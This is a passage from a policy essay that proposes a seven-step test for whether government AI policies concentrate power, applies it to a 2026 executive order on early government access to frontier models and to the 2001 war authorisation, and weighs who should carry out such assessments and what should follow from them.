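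For a power analysis, one team could play a minister who wants an unlawful result, and others could play the officials, supplier and auditor who might stop her. The exercise would be most useful for finding ways around a check. It would be weak evidence of who would refuse in practice, because players risk nothing by refusing.

### A test in seven steps

An assessor could combine these methods in the following order:

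1. Map control with the policy and without it. For each order that someone might want to abuse, list who has to cooperate, who could refuse, and who could replace them.
2. Trace each route by which control could shift. Compliance costs, restricted access, joint slowdowns, mutual dependence and centralised oversight are a starting list, and a premortem is a cheap way to add to it.
3. Assume the least trustworthy plausible office-holder. Give each post to someone who uses every power the text allows and reads every vague word in his own favour. He should be someone who could really get the job under the present rules of appointment.
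4. Assume much stronger AI. Go through the first three steps again, supposing that AI can do the work of everyone whose cooperation an order now needs.
5. Add the other policies in force, including those that belong to other departments or rest on older laws.
6. Ask who could reverse the policy, and how fast. The answer should name a person or body and give a number of votes or days, and it should allow for an office-holder who resists.
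7. Set indicators, review dates and an expiry date. Write down in advance which readings would lead to a change, because by the time they arrive someone will have a reason to explain them away.

Most of these steps have precedents. The first applies Dahl's question of what would have happened anyway to a whole institution. The third is roughly David Hume's advice in the 1740s that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. Environmental assessors have long considered the cumulative effects of several projects on the same river or forest. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) for decisions that are easy to correct, because a technology is usually hard to change by the time its harms are obvious. The last step resembles a proposal by Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) for policies with built-in signposts and triggers. The assumption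 of stronger AI comes from Davidson and colleagues' argument about cooperation. The list of routes is informal and probably incomplete.

Nobody has validated the whole procedure, and no study has shown that an assessor who follows all seven steps finds more real problems than an experienced official who simply spends an afternoon looking for them.

### The early-access order of June 2026

President Trump's June order on AI and software vulnerabilities, Executive Order 14409, is convenient to test this way because its operative text is only a few pages long. Forethought describes the order as giving parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is more tentative. It gave officials 60 days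 to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government that access. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework, calls the access "exclusive", but the order doesn't use that word, and developers may decline to take part.

The security case for the order is strong, since 30 days may be enough to find and patch some of the worst flaws before criminals can use the model. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate this work so that several agencies don't scan the same program while nobody checks another. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These organisations could hardly afford much of this themselves. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance,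 which represents large software companies, welcomed the order for prioritising critical infrastructure and early repairs, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

#### What changed

By May 2026 all five major American developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, examine models before release. The center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Comparing the order with a world where the government had no early access would therefore exaggerate its effect.

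The order mainly changed which officials have influence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) now chooses the covered models, while the Commerce Department is only consulted. The government also gained a say over trusted partners.

Meanwhile the civilian testing centre has become less visible. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that it had been told to stop publishing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November it had stopped, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación. Some observers think this could give the centre more influence and funding. It isn't clear that the order caused any of this, so an assessor should record it as a change in circumstances rather than an effect of the policy.

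#### An untrustworthy official with a better model

The NSA both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones. A software flaw is useful for either purpose, and an untrustworthy director could keep one secret in order to exploit it. The order mentions "use" requirements among the conditions for access but doesn't state them, though other laws still limit what the agency may do.

He could also favour some partners over others. Politics could plausibly affect these choices. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the NSA's leadership went through a political purge in 2025, and that AI developers have donated to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. These facts suggest that an assessor shouldn't rely on the character of whoever holds the post, though they don't show that anyone has misused the order.

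Stronger AI makes the same 30 days worth more. If a developer releases an important new model every 120 days and the government has each one 30 days early, the government is ahead of the public for

30 ÷ 120 = 25%

of the time. If important models arrive every 30 days, it is always ahead. It could also do more during each window, because a month with a system that replaces thousands of skilled hackers is worth much more than a month with one that assists a few. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else, so the public could wait a good deal longer than 30 days. (The Brennan Center reports that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, which would have tripled these figures.)

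#### The power that came from another law

Testing the order together with the other policies in force can reveal effects that testing it alone would miss. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its export powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended public access worldwide, and that Mythos 5 came back at first only for "trusted partners". The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

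An assessor who read only the order would have concluded that a developer could refuse to cooperate at little risk. One who also read the export rules might have asked what would happen if the department applied them to a model, though Protect Democracy says nobody had used this particular authority that way before. The directive means that a developer who considers refusing has to think about government powers outside the voluntary framework, but it doesn't show that the framework is a sham.

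#### Who could reverse it?

The President could revoke the order in a day, but undoing it would be slow for anyone else. Congress could pass a law, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both houses. A company that thought officials had treated it unfairly could not rely on the order in court, because by its terms the order creates no enforceable rights, though the company might have a claim under another law. Developers could stop taking part, but they would face the risks that the June directive made clear.

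Outsiders have learned part of what the framework contains. The White House completed it in August. It is unclassified, but an official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for it in September. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, and within two weeks the government had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy. Freedom of information law therefore works as a check, but slowly. If new models arrive every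 few weeks, a document that takes months to obtain will describe decisions about models that have already been replaced.

The order sets many deadlines for starting its measures, such as 30 days for the clearinghouse and 60 days for the framework, but none for reviewing or ending them.

### A version with stronger checks

A different order might keep the security benefits with less risk. The revised version in the comparison below, whose details are invented, adds a log, a second authorising body and an expiry date.

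| Feature | Order as signed | Revised version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | No logging duty | Agencies record who used each model before its release and for what purpose, and an outside body keeps the log | A list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a spy |
| Second authorising body | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and no outside body approves uses or partners | A judge or a bipartisan panel approves uses other than testing and defence, and hears appeals from rejected partners | Delay, and more people who know secrets |
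| Expiry date | None | The arrangement ends after two years unless Congress renews it | Useful work could stop because Congress is late |

Most of the security benefit should remain. Testing and patching could have standing permission from the first day, so the second body would not delay them. In an emergency, officials could act first and ask for approval within three days. The log could record that someone searched a particular company's software but leave out any description of the flaws, which would make it much less useful to a thief.

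A president could not do all of this alone. He could create a second authorising body by executive order, but he could also dissolve it or dismiss its members, as the least trustworthy president would. The body's powers and its members' tenure have to come from someone he doesn't control, so in practice Congress would have to pass a law.

The expiry date has a precedent in a 2015 law that the clearinghouse relies on, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. According to Protect Democracy, those protections expired for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, most recently until September 30, 2026. A senior official said that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". An expiry date therefore carries a risk, since a budget dispute could shut down a defence that nobody opposes. But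 the deadline also gave Congress a regular chance to ask how the clearinghouse worked, and Protect Democracy used it to argue for faster disclosure. A sensible compromise would be to let patching continue after the deadline and end only the government's early access and its say over partners.

None of the additions would have affected the June directive to Anthropic, because it rested on export law. To cover directives like that one, the second body would also have to approve any order that suspends access to a model, whichever law officials use. This is probably the most valuable change, but an assessor would find it only by looking beyond the order being assessed.

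### The 2001 authorisation for military force

An unvalidated procedure should at least give sensible results on a case whose outcome is known. On September 14, 2001, three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised the President to use force against those "he determines" had planned or aided the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. The sentence granting this authority is about 60 words long.

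By 2016, according to a count by the Congressional Research Service, Presidents Bush and Obama had cited the authorisation 37 times for actions in 14 countries. They read it as also covering "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that is not in the text. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State, which al-Qaeda's leaders had disowned earlier that year.

Several of the seven steps would have raised concerns about the text. Mapping control would have shown that the President decides who the enemy is, without anyone's approval. An official who read vague words in his own favour could stretch "organizations" to include successors and allies. The authorisation had no expiry date, and Congress could end it only by passing a law, which the President could veto. The test for visibility gives a mixed result. Presidents must send Congress regular reports on the use of force, but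 in 2013 the Pentagon refused to publish its list of associated forces.

The other steps would have helped less. An assessor who assumed much better technology might have foreseen armed drones, which later let presidents use force in distant countries with little risk to American soldiers, but she might equally have predicted something that never happened. None of the steps would have let her predict Islamic State. At most, she could have concluded that some president would probably use the authorisation against a group that Congress had not considered, and that it would be hard to stop him.

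Hindsight makes the procedure look more effective than it is, for several reasons. The first is that people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable. In an experiment, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) described a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some readers how it ended. Those readers rated the outcome they had been given as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone who reads the 2001 text today knows that "he determines" turned out to matter, but an assessor in 2001 would have had many other phrases to consider, and perhaps two days to do it.

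Success on the 2001 authorisation is also weak evidence that a test would work on other cases. People write about the authorisation because it expanded, and anyone who designs a test for expanding powers probably has it in mind.

Some people may have foreseen the expansion. Barbara Lee, the one member of the House who voted against the authorisation, warned her colleagues about an open-ended war without a clear target. Congress had rejected a broader White House draft covering future terrorism in general, so its members did think about limits and believed they had set some. A written assessment might have shown them that those limits were weaker than they looked. It probably wouldn't have changed many votes that week, but it might have led them to add an expiry date, which would have required much less courage than voting no.

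### False alarms

A test that flags everything will catch every case that went wrong. It is harder to avoid flagging the cases that didn't, and two older authorisations suggest that the procedure isn't very good at this.

In 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which let President Eisenhower use force as he thought necessary to protect Taiwan. It would end when the President decided that the area was safe. The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964 gave President Johnson similarly broad authority in Southeast Asia, but Congress could also end it by a vote of both houses, which he could not veto. An assessor would have flagged both resolutions, and would probably have thought the Formosa Resolution more dangerous because it lacked this check. But no president went to war under the Formosa Resolution, which Congress repealed in 1974, while the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution became a legal basis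 for the Vietnam War.

Presidents did hold that power for 19 years, so someone who thinks unused power still counts could reasonably reply that the warning about Taiwan was correct. But if a warning counts as correct whether or not anyone uses the power, it can never be wrong, and officials would be right to ignore it.

As with automatic searches of logs, most warnings will be false if the real cases are rare. Suppose ten of 200 policies a year would cause a serious concentration of power. A fairly good test flags eight of those ten, but also flags 57 (30%) of the 190 harmless ones. Only eight of its 65 warnings, or about 12%, are right.

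Whether this matters depends on what happens after a warning. Suppose that a serious concentration of power does 100 units of harm, and that acting on a correct warning prevents half of it. The eight correct warnings are then worth

8 × 50 = 400 units

If each warning leads to an expiry date and a log of changes to settings, at a cost of one unit, the total cost is 65 and the test is well worth having. If each warning delays the policy by six months, at a cost of 20 units, the total is 1,300 and it would be better not to have the test. These numbers are invented, but it seems that a test whose warnings are usually wrong can justify minor precautions and very little else. Delaying a security policy could do much more harm than this, because criminals will stay active during the assessment. Officials who see 57 needless warnings a year will also take the other eight less seriously.

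The third and fourth steps are the most likely to cause false alarms, because almost any policy looks dangerous in the hands of a bad minister with superhuman software. The assessor can limit this by asking how much worse the policy is than its alternative under the same assumptions. If a bad minister could do the same damage without the policy, there is nothing to report. She could also insist that every warning name a post, an order its holder could give, and the people who can no longer refuse it. "The NSA director could refuse a bank early access, and the bank would have nobody to appeal to" would meet that standard and also suggest a remedy, while "This could concentrate power" would not qualify.

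The better long-term answer is to measure how often the procedure is wrong. Researchers could collect old policies, some that expanded and some that didn't, remove the names and dates, and give them to assessors who don't know the outcomes. One group would follow the seven steps, and another would simply read the text and say what worried them. The policies would need to be obscure, perhaps from state governments or smaller countries, because assessors would recognise famous cases like the 2001 authorisation. If the group using the procedure did no better, assessors could skip it.

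## Who should carry out the assessment, and what should follow from it?

Researchers can't measure how often such a test is wrong until somebody runs it. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have made anyone responsible for running one, and no bill before the US Congress appears to propose it. Many plans would examine AI companies, monitor how governments use AI or fund research, but none seems to require an official to find out who gains control from a policy before signing it.

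### What has been proposed

Most of the American bills would examine AI companies. The Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess how developers handle risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Someone assessing the policy itself would want to know how else a secretary could use that power, for instance against a company whose chief executive had criticised the president.

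A September 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes a little closer. It would have the Energy Department collect data on the likelihood of several harms, including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). This general monitoring might reveal that power was concentrating, but the bill would not require anyone to trace the change to a policy or examine a policy before it took effect. The same programme would recommend ways to manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, which would be among the largest transfers of power a government could make.

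Forethought would rather strengthen the people who could do the assessing. It wants more auditors, as well as training, technical fellows and custom AI tools for lawmakers and judges. It suggests attaching new rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. It also asks for someone to draft a plan for a national AI project in advance, with the safeguards described earlier. An assessor with such a plan could identify within a day which of those safeguards an emergency proposal lacked.

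Research funders have come closest to addressing this subject. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call covered twelve areas, and one of its examples of useful foundational research was "proposals for regulating AI without concentrating power". Typical grants would be $100,000 to $2 million a year for six to 18 months. The call closed on July 2, and in late November its web page listed no recipients. An earlier programme, Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million and chose 13 projects. One is a risk index of how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies. An assessor could borrow indicators from it, but an index that rates whole governments will probably be too coarse for judging a single contract.

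Grants like these may produce a method, but ministers won't have to use it. Stead and Hobbs hope that a clearer account of the risks will give decision-makers more incentive to consider them when making policy. That may work for officials who are already curious. For the others, the law will have to require it, and someone will have to be responsible for carrying it out.

### Four possible assessors

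The obvious candidates are the ministry that proposes the policy, a national audit office, a technology office that works for the legislature, and a panel of outsiders.

| Assessor | Independence | Access to secrets | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ministry | Low, since its own minister may gain power | Full for its own files, patchy elsewhere | Knows the policy, may know little about AI | Days |
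| Audit office | High if its head is hard to dismiss | A legal right to most records, weaker over intelligence agencies | Good with contracts and records, less used to forecasting | Months or years |
| Legislative technology office | Free of ministers, but not of the legislature's majority | Depends on its legal powers and its staff's clearances | Broad technical knowledge | Perhaps two weeks for a short answer, over a year for a full study |
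| Outside panel | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Usually little | Potentially the best, though many experts have ties to AI companies | Weeks, if it already exists |

The ministry proposing a policy is the only body sure to know about it before its adoption, but it is also the least likely to write that its minister will gain too much power. One solution is to ask the ministry for facts, such as who can give an order and who can refuse it, and leave the judgement to somebody else. If an official claims that three administrators must approve a change when only one is needed, an auditor can prove him wrong, but nobody can disprove his claim that the risk is "modest".

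An independent watchdog inside the government is a weaker solution than it looks. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within federal agencies. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law on notifying Congress, but she did not reinstate them.

The head of GAO, the congressional audit office, is much harder to remove, because the term lasts 15 years and only Congress can end it early. But Congress also controls GAO's budget, and in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it by nearly half (the final law left it roughly unchanged). Auditors are also more used to checking what has happened than judging what might happen. They would probably be most useful a year after adoption, when they could check whether the second approval the ministry promised exists.

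Skill is a problem for everyone, and it leads directly to the worry that the largest companies will capture the assessor. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings fill much of the gap in lawmakers' knowledge. It also gives lobbying figures for last year: $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The total, $48.5 million, is about eight times the $6 million that FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives as the most recent asking price for a revived technology office. (Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI.)

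An outside panel would have the same problem, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. But much of the assessment doesn't require expertise in AI. A retired procurement official can find out who could replace a supplier, and a constitutional lawyer can find out who could dismiss the auditor. Model developers will have less influence over the panel's conclusions if it consults them only on technical questions and publishes their answers.

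No single candidate does well on everything, so it seems best to divide the work. The ministry would supply the facts, a legislative office would judge them before the policy is adopted, and the audit office would check the results later. An outside panel could be reserved for rare and very large decisions, such as a national AI project.

The legislative office would need to look across committees as well as ministries. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into separate bills. The draft includes a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state regulation of how developers build models. The federal rules that could replace the state ones are in the Frontier Act, which is before its own committee. If Congress passed the ban without the replacement, control would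 move from state governments to developers, possibly without any committee having considered that outcome.

### The office that Congress closed

The US once had such an office. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when members felt, as one of them said, "outmanned and outgunned" by the executive's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a body with strong formal powers. Its board had six members from each party, drawn equally from the House and the Senate, and could subpoena documents by majority vote. Federal agencies had to give OTA information on request. The office set out options without recommending any, and over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and similar documents.

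Critics complained most often that OTA was slow. Participants in a 2018 workshop said its reports could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had sometimes made its decision. Others called OTA biased, often citing its work on President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of caring more about discrediting the shield than about analysing it objectively. Three reviewers picked by OTA's director supported the study, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence too. Representative Rush Holt said much later that OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

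That dispute was about physics, and whether a president has gained too much power is a far more contested question. An assessor who reports that one has can't expect an evenly divided board to protect her from the charge of bias, because such a board did not protect OTA.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, although OTA's budget was only $21.3 million a year. Supporters of the cut argued mainly that GAO and others already did the same work or could take it on. GAO did eventually take on some of it, but completed just 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, when it opened a dedicated office for them. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a proposal to write that GAO office into law. This may help a little, but a statute doesn't guarantee funding, because OTA's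 statute is still in force and OTA has had no staff for 30 years.

Advance funding would protect an assessor better than a statute would. Congress already funds veterans' medical care a year ahead. If it did the same for an assessor, members angry about a report would have some time to calm down before they could close her office. Permanent funding would go too far, because it would then be hard to remove an assessor who was bad at the job.

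On October 29 five House members, four of them Democrats, introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask for technical help, including on proposed laws, and the office would have to answer within 14 days. Major studies would still need the board's approval. The bill specifies no funding, earlier versions went nowhere, and FedScoop noted that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. If it did pass with $6 million, the office would be small. OTA's last full budget was worth $33.4 million in 2019 prices, and it produced about 34 documents a year, so the same output per dollar would give roughly

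34 × (6 ÷ 33.4) ≈ 6 documents a year

To limit partisan use, the bill tells the board to balance its major studies between the parties' requests as far as practicable, and requires a published annual count. That would stop one party from monopolising the office, but members could still ask only about their opponents' policies, and they will be strongly tempted to do so next year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and are promising a great many investigations, while a Republican remains president.

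A fixed list of triggers would be fairer than waiting for requests. The law could require an assessment of every measure that lets an official approve, suspend or reserve access to AI systems, whoever proposes it. Trump's June order would need an assessment, and so would the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would create a single federal department to approve every advanced AI system before deployment. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. An assessor who raised many concerns about the order but none about the new department would deserve to lose her funding.

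### What environmental review achieved

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, has given the United States its longest experience with compulsory assessment. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives. It may then go ahead even if the expected effects are harmful. The Supreme Court said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

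A duty of this kind can still change a decision, even one about national security. In the early 1990s the Energy Department was choosing a technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. Its secretary, Admiral James Watkins, later told Congress "thank God for NEPA", because there had been so much pressure to pick a technology that would have been wrong for the country. This is one official's recollection, and the end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for tritium. GAO found in 2014 that agencies collected little data on what their reviews cost or achieved, so it is unclear how typical Watkins's experience was.

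Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) gives a plausible explanation of how NEPA reviews work when they succeed. He studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to hire environmental analysts to write their environmental impact statements. Colleagues had reason to listen to these analysts because outsiders could challenge a poor statement in court. If he is right, a power-concentration assessment that nobody outside the ministry could challenge would have much less effect than NEPA has had.

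Reviews could also be very slow. The White House's environmental office examined 1,276 full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018, and found that half had taken more than three and a half years, with an average of four and a half. Big projects are slow for other reasons too, so the reviews don't explain all of the delay. Full statements are also rare, since about 95% of reviews are brief checks that an action belongs to a category already known to do little harm. But a three-year assessment of a frontier AI policy would be useless, because several generations of models would appear before it was finished.

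The courts made the reviews matter, but they also helped make them long, because agencies that fear lawsuits have a reason to write more. Environmental defenders are not the only ones who sue. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023) studied large energy and transport projects that had needed full environmental impact statements, and found that opponents had challenged nearly two-thirds of the solar projects in court. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A large developer could delay a safety rule for a year by arguing that the assessment had overlooked some effect on competition. This form of capture would be particularly awkward to deal with because the developer's objection might be valid.

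In May 2025 the Supreme Court greatly limited this kind of challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the board had said too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail is enough, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

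That should make environmental reviews faster, and the deference is probably a good model for AI assessments too. But AI assessments shouldn't copy the rule on separate projects. An assessor who treated the export rules as a separate project would have missed the pressure they put on developers under Trump's June order. A statute that requires power-concentration assessments should therefore say explicitly that they cover other powers the government already holds.

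### What should follow from a warning

Publishing the assessment is the weakest consequence. It costs almost nothing, and it may be enough when officials hadn't noticed an effect and are willing to fix it. But a minister who wants the extra power can ignore the assessment, and her opponents may not read it in time.

A minister has to do more if she must reply to the assessment. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, an independent committee reports on progress each year, and the government must answer in Parliament by mid-October. Also, once a minister has written that she knows the supplier will be hard to replace and accepts the risk, nobody can later call the dependence unforeseen. She might answer with a standard paragraph, but a vague reply to a specific warning will look evasive.

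At the next step up, a warning would trigger a safeguard, such as an expiry date or a log that an outsider keeps. Most of these safeguards will be unnecessary, but as the earlier calculation suggested, those that impose little burden can still be worth having. The minister should be able to decline a safeguard by giving her reasons in public, so that the decision stays with someone voters can remove. British listed companies may similarly depart from the corporate governance code if they explain why.

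A veto is much harder to defend. With the accuracy assumed in the earlier example, an assessor with a veto would block 57 harmless policies a year to stop eight harmful ones. She would also become one of the most powerful people in the country. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. His complaint is about approving models, but it applies more strongly to approving the government's own policies. Anyone planning to seize power would try to control the assessor first, because she could then approve his policies and block everyone else's.

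For a few decisions that would be very hard to undo, such as removing the last human from a military chain of command, a warning from the assessor should perhaps stop the policy until the legislature has voted on it. The assessor could then delay the policy, but elected members would still decide. This check would be weaker if the president's party controlled the legislature, because members may approve the policy without reading the assessment.

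Even an assessor who can only demand replies has some power, since her warnings might end a contract or a minister's career. Her own office should therefore have to pass the test she applies to government policy. She should serve a single fixed term, so that she has no reason to please whoever would reappoint her. A separate body should be able to correct her factual errors. Every few years, somebody should publish how many of her warnings came true and how many serious shifts in power she missed. If the record is poor, the legislature should let the scheme lapse.

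### Urgent measures

People who work on security object that rivals won't wait for an assessment. They are right about some measures. When the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its contract terms, even a 14-day assessment would have come too late. But many measures that sound urgent leave more time. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the framework for early access to models, and an assessor working alongside them could have finished a short assessment in the first two weeks without delaying anyone.

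A short assessment might be a single page. It would state who can now give an order, who can refuse it, who could reverse the policy and when the policy ends. The assessor would leave out market shares, expert ratings and anything else that takes months to collect.

The law on covert action, which covers some of a president's most secret and urgent decisions, offers a useful precedent for real emergencies. The president must normally approve a covert operation in writing beforehand. If there is no time, someone must record the decision as it is made, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. An AI measure could take effect at once on similar terms, with the assessment page due two days later and, if necessary, a classified annex for the legislature's intelligence committees.

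Officials will be tempted to treat too many measures as emergencies. Rules under NEPA long allowed "alternative arrangements" in emergencies, and in 2008 the White House used them to let the Navy continue sonar training that it had planned well in advance. A federal judge held that there was no emergency. The Supreme Court later lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, but did not decide whether there had been an emergency. To discourage overuse of the fast route, the law could make any measure that uses it expire after a year unless the legislature extends it, with no such limit on measures that go through the ordinary assessment.

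The fuller review would come about six months after adoption, when there are logs and staffing records to examine. It would work much better if the first page contained testable predictions. Paul Culhane (1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental statements with what happened afterwards. He found few that were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly right, partly because many were too vague to test. An auditor can test "The agency could return to manual decisions within 90 days" by trying it in one office, but has no clear way to test "The agency will retain adequate flexibility."

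The law also has to specify what happens to the policy if the review never appears. If the policy lapsed automatically, an assessor could end it by working slowly, and if it continued automatically, a ministry could protect it by withholding records. The law could have the policy lapse only if the audit office certifies that the ministry failed to hand over what the assessor asked for, and let it continue if the assessor is late.
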